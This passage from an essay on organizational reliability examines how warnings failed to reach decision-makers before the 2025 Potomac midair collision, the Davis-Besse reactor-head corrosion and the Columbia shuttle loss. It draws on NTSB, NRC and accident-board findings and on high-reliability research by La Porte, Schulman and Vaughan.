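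A conflict alert sounded in the tower 26 seconds before the collision. The controller asked whether the helicopter had the jet in sight and then told it to pass behind the jet. One of the helicopter's pilots happened to press the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, and this blocked the instruction. The instructor again asked for visual separation, and the controller again agreed. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

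Visual separation is a very pure form of local discretion, because the controller hands the decision to the person closest to the danger. In this case that person, the instructor, was badly informed. The NTSB concluded that he had reported the traffic in sight without positively identifying it. He was wearing night vision goggles against a background of city lights, and because of poor radio reception he missed the word "circling", which would have warned him about the jet's turn. Deference to expertise requires finding out who knows most about the problem, and a pilot's confident answer is weak evidence that he does.

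The high-tempo mode did not develop properly either. A supervisor decided when one controller should do both jobs. The tower's procedures listed seven factors for him to consider but did not explain how to weigh them, and in 2023 the tower had dropped the rule that he record when and why he combined the jobs. The Board thought that having to record a reason had made supervisors more likely to consider the risk. The controllers La Porte and Consolini studied seemed to gather round a busy colleague almost by instinct, but that depends on somebody noticing that the colleague is busy. Controllers at Reagan National had worked close to the limit for so long that having to "make it work" had become routine.

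### The close calls

The danger had been visible for years. The table shows some of the evidence the NTSB assembled after the accident about aircraft near Reagan National.

| Source | Period | Helicopter close calls or related events |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85, among 16,116 reports |
| Voluntary reports by controllers | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26, among 520 reports |
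| Mandatory reports by controllers | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90, among 172,518 reports |
| Radar records of airliners and helicopters | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None |

Most of the 15,214 passes were probably harmless. The pilots may have been watching the other aircraft and keeping clear, which radar records do not show. Only 85 passes brought the aircraft within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically, but that is still about two a month, and all 85 involved an airliner coming in to land.

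Written reports of a helicopter and an airplane coming too close were easy to lose among the others. They made up only about one in 1,900 mandatory reports, so an analyst who read a hundred a day would have found one roughly every three or four weeks. Among the controllers' voluntary reports, the share was one in twenty, presumably because people chose what to write about.

One of the usual measures of safety was least informative about the place where the two aircraft collided. It counts how often the collision-avoidance system on airliners tells pilots to climb or descend because another aircraft is dangerously close. Between 2020 and 2025, the system issued 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with a national average of 21.7, which made the airport look safer than average. But the system does not issue these instructions close to the ground, where they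 might do more harm than good, and the approach to runway 33 crosses the helicopter route at low altitude. On the night of the accident, the jet was too low to receive one.

The FAA also had a program that scanned radar tracks for risky encounters and sent them to reviewers. It flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls throughout that period. The rules allowed visual separation, so a helicopter could pass alarmingly close to an airliner without anyone breaking a rule, and the reviewers could not find out by checking for violations that the rules themselves were the hazard.

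Nobody outside the FAA could easily have done better. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, saw its own pilots' reports but not the radar data on how close aircraft came to each other. The Army did not take part in the industry's data-sharing programme or collect flight data from its helicopters. It therefore did not know that, in the 13 months to the end of January 2025, about half the flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit. One changed its procedures when it found out, which suggests that telling operators would have helped.

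### What the controllers proposed

The tower's controllers recognized the danger without any of these databases. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers formed a working group on helicopter traffic. They proposed moving the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport eastwards, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. One member told investigators that the proposal went to the tower's manager, but said he knew of no action or formal reply. The group raised the idea again in later years. Another member remembered hearing that the route had to stay because of security or "continuity of government operations", meaning plans to keep the government running in a crisis.

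That may have been a good reason. Military and government helicopters need some way through Washington, and any other route has disadvantages. But the NTSB found no record of the requests or of any reply, so it is impossible to know whether anyone compared the need for the route with the chance of a collision. The working group's members recalled getting no explanation from higher levels, whereas the carrier officers who argued over the next day's flying heard one another's reasons.

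In 2022 they made a smaller request, asking the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart so that pilots would take extra care there. One of them was where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office received the request in 2023 and turned it down because hotspots are defined as places on the ground at airports and the chart's specification did not include them. The same package contained changes to helicopter zone boundaries that the group had drawn up after noise complaints, and the FAA adopted those.

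A tower manager could propose moving the route, but only a regional director could approve it. The directors also had to review each helicopter chart every year, and the FAA could not produce any record of such reviews for Washington. The controllers knew the most about the problem but could not change the route themselves. The directors had no deadline for answering a proposal, and each year without a collision made it easier to leave the route where it was.

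The controllers did have the power to tell a helicopter to wait until a landing aircraft had passed, much as a sailor with stop authority can halt a landing on a carrier. But they had to do this for each helicopter, and the route was still there for the next one. An organization can be good at noticing errors without being able to remove their causes. After the accident, the FAA restricted the airspace at once. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB formally urged the FAA to close the stretch of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use, and three days later the FAA removed that stretch from the charts.

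### Why nobody acted

Controllers at the tower seem to have been mostly unafraid to speak up. They said they were comfortable using the confidential reporting system and raising concerns with local managers, and they filed about forty confidential reports a year. The NTSB did find fear elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic branch, where some staff worried about retaliation and one safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. The Board concluded that management had eroded the safety culture of the whole branch. But encouraging people to speak more freely would have done little for the proposal to move Route 4, which failed after people had spoken up several times through what looked like the proper channels.

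The Board could not enforce its advice to the FAA. After two midair collisions in 2015, it asked the FAA and three private companies that run control towers to use the accidents as examples in controllers' training. All three companies did so, but the FAA replied that it already taught controllers to recognize threats and errors, and that everyone then employed had completed the course by the end of 2017. It later declined to add the examples, and in 2023 the Board closed the matter, classifying the FAA's response as unacceptable. FAA headquarters apparently believed the training was a safeguard, but when investigators interviewed the controllers at Reagan National after the 2025 collision, none of them recognized the name of the method or the ideas behind it.

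NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The Board put the FAA first in its statement of probable cause, for placing a helicopter route close to an approach path, failing to review it and failing to act on recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on visual separation. It faulted the helicopter's crew for failing to keep clear of the jet, the tower team for losing track of the situation under a heavy workload, and the Army for not teaching its pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong.

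The FAA had shown in 2001 that it could act as a unit within minutes. Officials at the centre had decided what to do and needed hundreds of local facilities to carry it out. At Reagan National, the people who knew about the problem worked in one tower and the people who could decide what to do were several levels above them, so success depended on information and requests travelling upwards. An organization may be excellent at passing orders down but poor at passing information and requests up, and its response to a sudden crisis would not reveal this weakness.

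### Repairs that hide a fault

The Army's pilots generally believed that a helicopter at or below 200 feet on Route 4 was safely clear of aircraft landing on runway 33, but the route had never offered such protection. One instructor's experience shows how experienced pilots could believe this for years. He had flown Route 4 about two hundred times and had met traffic for runway 33 fewer than ten times. Whenever he came near that traffic's path, the tower told him to wait. Because the controllers' good work kept him safe, he did not discover that the route was dangerous.

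A rough calculation shows how easily such a fault can go unnoticed. Suppose that one time in a hundred, a controller is too busy to hold the helicopter. A pilot who meets landing traffic ten times then has a 90% chance (0.99^10) of never seeing the practice fail. About 520 flights used the northern part of the route in the 13 months before the accident. If one in twenty met traffic for runway 33, that makes 26 encounters, and the practice would fail about once in four years, usually without an accident. The one-in-a-hundred rate is an assumption, and the true safety margin was probably thinner. Radar data from 2018 to 2025 show helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 coming within 500 feet of arriving or departing aircraft between five and six times a month. No single pilot would have learned this from his own experience, so somebody had to combine everyone's.

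Vaughan's research helps explain how an organization gets into this position. She is best known for the term normalization of deviance, which means accepting a warning sign as routine because it has not yet led to disaster. The NTSB similarly describes a "gradual normalization" of visual separation around the airport. Au (2022), in *Q&A with Diane Vaughan, Author of Dead Reckoning*, calls her book a historical ethnography of the air traffic control system from its emergence. She spent long periods watching controllers work and also followed the outside decisions about technology, budgets and rules that affected them. Understanding Society's *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023) praises her attention to the FAA and the laws behind it. In her account, controllers keep the system safe partly by repairing problems created by other people's decisions.

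This fits what the Berkeley researchers saw, but none of their three modes gives a person who keeps correcting the same problem a way to get its cause fixed. La Porte and Consolini describe changes in authority that last for minutes or hours and end when the traffic thins or the danger passes. The fault in Route 4 lasted for decades. On almost every shift, the controllers managed it successfully, the workload fell, and everyone returned to routine with the route unchanged.

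Most of the NTSB's recommendations are meant to help people notice problems. It wants the FAA to agree on a definition of a close encounter, publish a database of them and tell operators promptly when their aircraft are involved. It also wants supervisors to log their reasons for combining jobs, and an independent panel to examine the safety culture. Its recommendation that the FAA carry out annual chart reviews properly comes closer to addressing the problem of authority, because the reviews require a decision-maker to look at the route even if nobody has complained. But the reviews were already required before the collision, and nobody had made sure that the directors did them.

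## Nuclear power plants

At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, around 1990, more than one job in ten consisted of checking other people's work. The Berkeley group came to study how the plant stayed reliable and had not planned to look at regulation. In *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, La Porte and Thomas (1993) explain that they added the topic because the plant held itself to stricter standards than the government required, which the literature on regulated companies had not led them to expect. The team spent over 100 person-days there and interviewed more than 100 people. The plant was running unusually well at the time, and La Porte and Thomas do not claim it was typical of the industry.

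The checkers' authority mattered most during refuelling, when workers open the reactor and do many jobs close to radioactive parts. Anyone in the radiation protection unit who sees a dangerous practice or a broken rule can, and should, halt the work until somebody has solved the problem and written it up, and nobody can appeal the decision. A sailor on a flight deck has much the same authority to stop work, but a halt at a nuclear plant can last far longer, and each reactor earned about $2.4 million a day when running. During the fieldwork, managers were trying to cut one refuelling from about 90 days to 70, which was worth some $40 million. One member of the unit admitted that halting work could be awkward.

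The high cost of an idle reactor also helps explain why the company paid for so much checking. The roughly 125 checking posts on site cost about $100,000 each a year, or $12.5 million in total, which one reactor earned in just over five days. La Porte and Thomas worried that tighter budgets would weaken the checking and that a new generation of staff might forget its purpose.

### Procedures and agreement

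Diablo Canyon had over 4,500 written procedures, and the number was growing by about 10% a year. One senior engineer thought the plant was 80% of the way to having a procedure for everything.

However, procedures can be wrong. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) reports an industry analysis of 180 significant events from 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes and attributed 52% of them to human performance. Within that group, 43% were deficient procedures or documents and 16% were failures to follow procedures. These shares equal about 22% and 8% of all root causes, so perfect compliance with procedures would have left most of the causes in place.

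Paul Schulman, a political scientist in the Berkeley group, studied maintenance at the plant. His 1993 article, "The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability", described how much the work depended on departments winning each other's agreement. If the maintenance department wants to take a cooling pump out of service, operations has to agree to run without it, engineering has to confirm that the remaining pumps are enough, and radiation protection has to approve the conditions for the workers. Any department can object, but all of them will soon need one another's cooperation again, so they have good reason to explain their objections and change the plan until everyone can accept it.

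Schulman thought that this arguing protected what he called conceptual slack, in which people keep considering several competing interpretations of the plant's state. Psych Safety glosses the term as "divergent analytical perspectives". The slack is a reserve of explanations rather than of money, time or staff. If the pump starts to vibrate, an operator may suspect a worn bearing, a technician a faulty sensor, and an engineer a recent change to the pipework. If the most senior of them picks the sensor, somebody will replace it and the others may stop looking. If all three explanations stay open, the group has to find a test that can distinguish between them.

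According to Traficom, staff at Diablo Canyon also stayed open to other explanations by reminding themselves that they had neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail. Schulman (2021) cites a report of a maintenance manager at a nuclear plant who had just revised a procedure and told his supervisors how to present it to their crews: "Don't let them think we've thought of everything".

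La Porte and Thomas found that the checking groups answered to several levels of the company, some of them 200 miles away in San Francisco. These reporting lines made it harder for any one manager to suppress an unwelcome reading.

| Group at the plant | What it checked | Whom it answered to |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation protection | Workers' exposure and radiation rules | Assistant plant manager for operations |
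| Quality control | Whether work met its technical specification | Plant manager |
| On-site safety review group | Anything it thought relevant to safety | Safety and regulatory offices in San Francisco |
| Quality assurance | Procedures, and the work of the other checkers | Senior vice president for nuclear power |

Some of these groups competed to find significant errors that the others had missed. The plant also convened about 130 technical review groups a year, each drawing people from several departments to find the root cause of a problem. These reviews often ended with yet another procedure, which could have made the plant rigid. La Porte and Thomas were not very worried, because the people writing the procedures assumed that each one had a flaw.

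How easily staff can correct a bad procedure also matters. Bourrier later did fieldwork at five nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, and found that informal departures from the rules were frequent at some and rare at others. She attributes the difference largely to how each plant was organized. A worker who can get a faulty instruction changed the same day has less reason to work around it quietly.

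### Slow agreement and fast shutdown

Carrier crews have little time together and rely on fairly simple rules that everybody knows. At Diablo Canyon, many people had worked together for years and knew one another's strengths and habits, so they could handle subtler arrangements. They also had more time to make decisions, since a review group can spend days on a valve that might be faulty, while a deck crew has seconds to decide whether an aircraft can land.

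Schulman (2004), in *General attributes of safe organisations*, separates organizations that try to rule out certain events altogether from those that concentrate on recovering when things go wrong. A nuclear plant is mainly of the first kind. Its staff try to identify the conditions that could lead to a disaster and stay well away from them. Schulman counts a loss of trust and cooperation between departments among these conditions, along with excessive temperatures and pressures. If the departments stop believing each other, they will either negotiate over the cooling pump only as a formality or fight over it.

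A single control-room operator can shut a reactor down without negotiation if they think it is in a dangerous condition, or in one that nobody has analysed. Schulman calls this a deliberate bias towards too much caution, because the plant can survive a needless shutdown. Restarting the reactor requires the agreement of many people.

Shutting down a reactor does not end the danger at once, because the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling. The core at Three Mile Island melted after the reactor had shut down. The rule about unanalysed conditions works only because the staff know what normal operation looks like. Schulman notes that high-reliability organizations run technology they understand well, from physical principles and long experience.

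### How workers raise concerns

American nuclear workers have more formal ways to object than most employees. Federal rules require each plant to identify and correct faults promptly, so plants keep a corrective-action system in which staff report a problem and others rank it, assign it and record the repair. For a serious fault, the plant must also find the cause and act to keep it from happening again.

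A worker who distrusts this system can go directly to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), without telling a manager. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at each plant and tries to protect the identity of workers who report concerns to it. Federal law forbids the company to punish a worker for raising a safety concern, whether inside the plant or with the regulator. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate the worker with back pay. The NRC can separately fine the company.

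The Reagan National controllers' proposal to move the helicopter route left no record, while a nuclear plant's corrective-action system gives each report a number and an owner. But the owner may still rank the problem too low or accept the wrong explanation and close the report.

### The regulator and the industry's own reviewers

During the Berkeley study, only two professional NRC inspectors worked permanently at Diablo Canyon, a site with up to 2,000 workers. They could not expect to find most problems themselves, so the senior inspector insisted that the plant report its own. Penalties were much higher if the NRC found a problem first. When an error was found in the appendix to an engineering drawing that the plant had filed seven years earlier, the NRC fined the company and made it check all its drawings. A senior radiation manager said he met visiting inspectors with a list of the plant's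 four or five worst problems and asked them to tell him if his solutions weren't working.

The inspectors also had a good deal of informal power because they could delay a restart. Managers usually did what an inspector hinted at, even when they thought it an unnecessary expense, but they resisted changes they believed would make the plant less safe. La Porte and Thomas thought that the threat of penalties explained some of the plant's behaviour, but that professional pride had become at least as important.

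Diablo Canyon's later record is less flattering. Legal Planet's *Multiple failures exposed Diablo Canyon to higher risk* (2011) discusses a fault that went unnoticed for 18 months. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, had pointed out that the NRC spent about 6,300 person-hours a year on each plant, roughly three full-time jobs, and looked at only 5% of the plant's records. Legal Planet inferred that there might be 19 more problems for each one the inspectors identified. The true figure is probably lower, because inspectors try to choose the important records rather than a random sample, and the plant's own staff also look for problems. Still, outside inspection on this scale can only sample what the plant does.

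A regulator may also disagree with its own inspector. In the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, a former NRC inspector at the plant describes reviewing about 20 cases a year in which the company had judged whether doubtful equipment was still fit for use. In 2011 the company decided that all its safety equipment would withstand stronger earthquakes than it had previously assumed. The inspector objected to the company's method and eventually filed a formal dissent, which the NRC rejected in 2014. The dissent procedure at least required senior officials to answer him in writing.

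After Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up their own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, spend about two weeks at a plant watching people work. Whereas the NRC enforces minimum requirements, INPO compares a plant with the best practice its reviewers know of. It gives each plant a confidential rating, which is shared with the chief executives of the other companies and can affect the plant's insurance premiums.

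Companies do not normally let competitors' staff inspect them, but nuclear companies do so through INPO because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them and bring costly new rules for the whole industry. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk. Federal law also requires every reactor's owner to help pay for a serious accident at any other, with a maximum contribution of more than $100 million per reactor. In INPO's early years, the United States had about 110 reactors. If all were equally safe, a company that owned one could expect 109 out of every 110 accidents to happen at reactors owned by others.

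Peer pressure can still be slow. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Peer review is also vulnerable to common-cause failure, because reviewers from the same industry tend to share its assumptions.

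### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. It should have been held in place by more than six inches of steel. The workers cleared away the deposits around it and found a cavity about the size of a football.

The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The acid does little damage as a dry powder on a hot surface, but when wet it can eat through ordinary steel. Water had leaked through the cracked nozzle for years, and the acid had dissolved the full thickness of the lid at that point. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick remained, and it was meant to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure. It was holding back water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch and had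 started to bulge. In 2004, the NRC estimated that the lining would have burst after another two to thirteen months of operation.

A burst lining might not have led to a meltdown, because the plant had emergency pumps to replace lost water. But the company later found that debris could have blocked the supply to those pumps in such an accident. Allowing for this and other defects, the NRC estimated the chance of core damage over the final year at about six in a thousand. Matthews (2005), in *Nuclear Safety*, calls the event a "near-hit" and discusses it alongside the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

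Workers found boric acid on the lid at successive refuellings, and in 2000 they photographed rust-coloured deposits streaming from the openings around its base. From 1999 the filters on the radiation monitors inside the containment building kept clogging, and staff eventually had to change them every day or two. A laboratory found iron oxide (rust) in the particles. Boric acid also coated the air coolers, which needed repeated cleaning. Staff recorded these problems in the corrective-action system.

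Because joints above the lid had leaked before at plants of this design, managers assumed that the acid came from there and had dried harmlessly on the hot steel. This explanation also made the problem less urgent, because the plant's licence allowed a small leak from a joint but none through the metal of the reactor vessel or its nozzles. Engineers had proposed cutting larger openings so that people could inspect and clean the whole lid, but managers repeatedly postponed the work. Each refuelling that ended without an accident made the deposits seem more ordinary, an example of normalization of deviance.

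This is roughly what Schulman's conceptual slack should prevent. The dried-acid explanation did not account for the rust in the filters, and someone defending a rival explanation would have asked where the iron was coming from. At Davis-Besse, different people handled the filters, the coolers and the lid as separate maintenance problems, and the favoured explanation was good enough for each one on its own.

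### The delayed inspection

The NRC had a chance to intervene before anyone knew about the hole. Early in 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles of the same kind, which could eventually let the pressure eject a nozzle. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its next refuelling, due at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the December deadline, but the NRC then agreed with the company on a shutdown date of 16 February.

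The NRC's own inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The report also found that the staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before they would close a plant, although the law required the company to give reasonable assurance of safety. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, disputed the findings. The staff were weighing the risk of cracked nozzles and did not know about the hole. Even so, they had reversed the bias that Schulman found in control rooms, where doubt about the reactor's condition is itself a reason to stop.

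The staff also relied on the company's account of its earlier inspections, some of which was false. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The NRC had already fined it $5.45 million. Two inspectors can oversee a large plant through self-reporting only if the reports are honest, and a company that has ignored a problem for years has a strong motive to make its past inspections sound better than they were.

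An NRC task force that reviewed the case in 2002 blamed the plant, the industry and the NRC itself for failing to follow up on what they already knew about boric acid and nozzle cracks. NRC inspectors had known about several of the symptoms. Nobody had seen the bare metal under the deposits, but workers had noticed and reported enough to justify looking. The clearest failure was in the decisions that followed, when managers accepted a convenient explanation and the NRC then gave them more time.

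Reason had described the managers' difficulty twelve years earlier. Spending on production brings quick and fairly certain results, while spending on safety mostly produces an absence of accidents, which is easy to misread. Cleaning the lid properly would have lengthened a refuelling by a definite number of days, but leaving it dirty had no visible consequences until 2002.

### Regulating culture, and the regulator's independence

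The NRC has never found an easy way to regulate how managers interpret bad news. Wellock (2021), in *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment*, suggests that perhaps no other nuclear regulator has supported so much research on organization and safety, or been so cautious about turning it into rules. A company can contest a finding that its managers are complacent more easily than a measurement of a pipe's thickness. In 2011 the NRC published a policy statement that describes the safety culture it expects of companies but does not legally require it.

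The NRC's independence has since become less secure. The law that created the NRC gives its five commissioners fixed terms and allows the president to remove them only for specified causes, such as neglect of duty. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their important regulations to the White House for review. In May he told the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, on the grounds that excessive caution had stopped the country from building them. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

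None of this shows that any plant has become less safe, and people in both parties have long complained about slow licensing. But at Davis-Besse, the regulator hesitated to impose an expensive shutdown on uncertain evidence. Its commissioners had little reason to fear for their jobs then, and commissioners who can be fired without cause have one more reason to hesitate.

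## NASA and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers at NASA and its contractors had known for two weeks that something had hit the left wing during launch. They asked three times for photographs that might show the damage, but never got them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces these requests through e-mails, logs and meeting transcripts, so we can see quite closely how the hierarchy failed to use what its experts knew.

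The shuttle launched attached to a large fuel tank covered with insulating foam. On 16 January, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of foam the size of a large cooler broke off and hit the front edge of the wing. It made a hole in one of the hard, heat-resistant panels of reinforced carbon-carbon that protected the edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas flowed through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium frame from the inside.

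### Sixteen days in January

Analysts reviewing the launch films noticed the strike the morning after launch. They had never seen a piece that large hit a shuttle that late in its climb, and no camera had a clear view of the impact. According to the Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, senior managers agreed that afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike, that it was not a safety problem and that work on it could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

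The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers from NASA and its contractors, took over the analysis. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, co-led the team. The table shows the main attempts to get a look at the wing.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | The head of the film analysts asked Wayne Hale, a launch manager, for images of the wing in orbit | Hale agreed to look into it and telephoned a military representative on 22 January |
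| 19 January | Rocha asked by e-mail whether the crew would inspect the wing | Nobody replied |
| 21 January | A contractor's manager asked Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration, what it would take to get images | Austin telephoned a military support office for information |
| 21 January | Rocha e-mailed his engineering managers on behalf of the whole team | One of them told him the next day that the shuttle's managers were not requesting images |
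| 22 January | The military began to identify equipment that could take the images | NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes |
| 23 January | Two mission operations staff raised Rocha's concern with a flight director | He checked with a colleague and called it "a dead issue" |
| 29 January | A headquarters safety official discussed a military offer of help with the head of space flight | NASA would accept images only if they did not interfere with the mission, and nobody took any |

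Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. When she learned of the calls to the military on 22 January, she asked several senior managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that its members wanted images. The team took the cancellation as a final answer to its own request, although it was partly a response to Hale's call.

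The next day, NASA's liaison asked the military not to spend resources on future requests until they were confirmed through official channels. The procedural fault that NASA had found and corrected was the informal route by which the engineers had nearly got their pictures. That day, Mission Control also told the crew about the strike, in case a reporter asked, and assured them that it was no concern for the return.

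Managers declined for several reasons. They thought foam was too light to do serious damage, and they knew that earlier strikes had led only to repairs. They expected the images to be poor, and Ham worried that turning the shuttle to expose the wing would interrupt the crew's experiments. She also thought there was not much anyone could do about damage in orbit.

They had checked very little of this. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could show, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had asked about quality or cost. On the morning of the cancellation, Ham asked by e-mail whether the foam's density ruled out dangerous damage. Austin's reply that afternoon began with "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. After the accident, NASA worked out that another shuttle, Atlantis, might just have reached the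 crew before their supplies ran out if managers had learned of the damage early enough. A rescue would have been very risky, but managers had not tried to find out whether the crew needed one because they believed they had no options.

Ham and her colleagues did listen to an expert, Calvin Schomburg, who told them to expect damage to two or three tiles, which NASA could replace after landing. But he specialized in the tiles that covered the shuttle's underside, and the foam had hit a carbon panel. The managers made much the same mistake as the controller at Reagan National who trusted the helicopter pilot's confident answer.

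### Challenger and the accepted fault

NASA had lost the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and in unusually cold weather one joint let hot gas escape. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her 1996 book on the decision to launch.

Roberto (2007), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, summarizes the process she described. Engineers had not expected any erosion of the O-rings. When they found a little after an early flight, they called it an anomaly, but the shuttle had returned safely. When it happened again, they reasoned that the joint had enough redundancy to cope. As the erosion grew worse on later flights, they widened the range they considered acceptable. Each decision differed only slightly from the one before, so nobody had to decide at any single moment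 to fly with a joint that did not work as designed.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential Rogers Commission, objected that NASA was treating successful flights as evidence of safety when the erosion was a warning. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, recalls his finding that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, NASA still had a 79% chance (0.99^24) of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. On the managers' estimate, that chance was almost 100%, so the clean record did little to show who was right.

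The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a postponement because of the forecast cold. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers eventually approved the launch. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA had made the contractor prove that launching was unsafe, rather than that it was safe. The engineers could not do this because no shuttle had ever launched in such cold, so their lack of data weakened their case even though it was a good reason to wait.

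Many people explained the decision as groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to agree. Vaughan pointed out that 34 people took part in the teleconference and that some did not know each other. If she is right that the decision grew out of years of earlier ones, a better-run meeting might not have changed it.

Foam followed a similar course. The shuttle's original requirements allowed no debris to hit it, but foam hit it repeatedly. Two flights before Columbia's last, a piece from the same part of the tank struck one of the boosters. Managers cleared the next flight, arguing that nothing had changed and that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. Even if each flight had a 1% chance of such damage, the chance of none in 112 flights would be about one in three (0.99^112).

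Ham had attended that review, and during Columbia's flight she wrote to her boss that its rationale "was lousy then and still is". But the review had set a precedent, so anyone who now called the foam a threat to the flight would be contradicting a decision that many of the same managers and engineers had taken part in just one mission earlier.

### Why dissent did not get through

NASA had put up posters that read, "If it's not safe, say so". Rocha quoted them on 22 January in an e-mail in which he called the refusal to seek images wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day, a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the images for him, but he declined because he thought the managers would not change their minds without definitive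 data.

The engineers needed pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they had to show that it was bad before anyone would get them the pictures. A contractor's manager had told the team that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the Board asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. As on the eve of Challenger's launch, the people who were worried had to prove that there was danger.

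The team's status made this harder. Under NASA's procedures, such a group should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a responsible manager in the shuttle programme, but nobody gave it that status. Rocha sent his request through the engineering department, partly because mission managers had taken so little part in the team's work. The managers then regarded the request as something engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed.

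On 24 January the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, and so many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit. It had also used a computer model, Crater, on a piece of foam about 400 times larger than those used to calibrate it. An hour later, McCormack gave the Mission Management Team a short spoken summary without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham focused on his conclusion that the flight was safe, though the shuttle might need some tile repairs. Nobody asked for the supporting analysis or for minority views. Some people listening by telephone could not hear part of the discussion, and the official minutes left out the foam strike. The rules required the management team to meet every day, but it met only five times during the flight.

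The schedule also put pressure on managers. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the Board's report, describes NASA's determination to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. By December 2002 the schedule had no spare time left. Ham was to chair many of the meetings leading up to the next shuttle flight, and most of her questions about the foam concerned that flight. She recognized that the argument for flying was weak and told the manager responsible to start thinking hard about it, but she was focused on the next launch while Columbia was still in orbit. The evidence about motives is indirect, and the Board claimed only that the schedule may have influenced the managers' decisions.

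The safety staff were supposed to be less exposed to this pressure. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but left the safety staff at each space flight centre under that centre's director. These staff also depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. At Diablo Canyon, by contrast, some of the checkers answered to offices outside the plant.

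On 22 January an official from the headquarters safety office raised the question of images with two other safety officials. One had heard that the strike was within NASA's past experience, and the other, the agency's highest-ranking safety official, deferred to the shuttle's managers. The safety staff mentioned the strike in their log only twice during the flight, the second time to note that a safety engineer agreed with the analysis. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), another chapter of the Board's report, adds that the shuttle's safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. They could have taken the engineers' request to NASA's leaders without going through Ham, but they had come to rely on the judgement of the managers they were meant to check.

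### The problem of hindsight

The warnings in these e-mails look clearer than they were because readers now know that the wing had a hole in it. The Debris Assessment Team concluded that the flight was safe. Rocha accepted this on 26 January after talking to Boeing's analysts, and when a manager questioned a group of engineers the next day, they all agreed. They had concentrated on the tiles and the landing-gear door rather than the carbon panels. Crater had predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted the result because they knew that it tended to overestimate damage from small debris. A manager who had read everything would have found that most of the experts expected Columbia to land safely.

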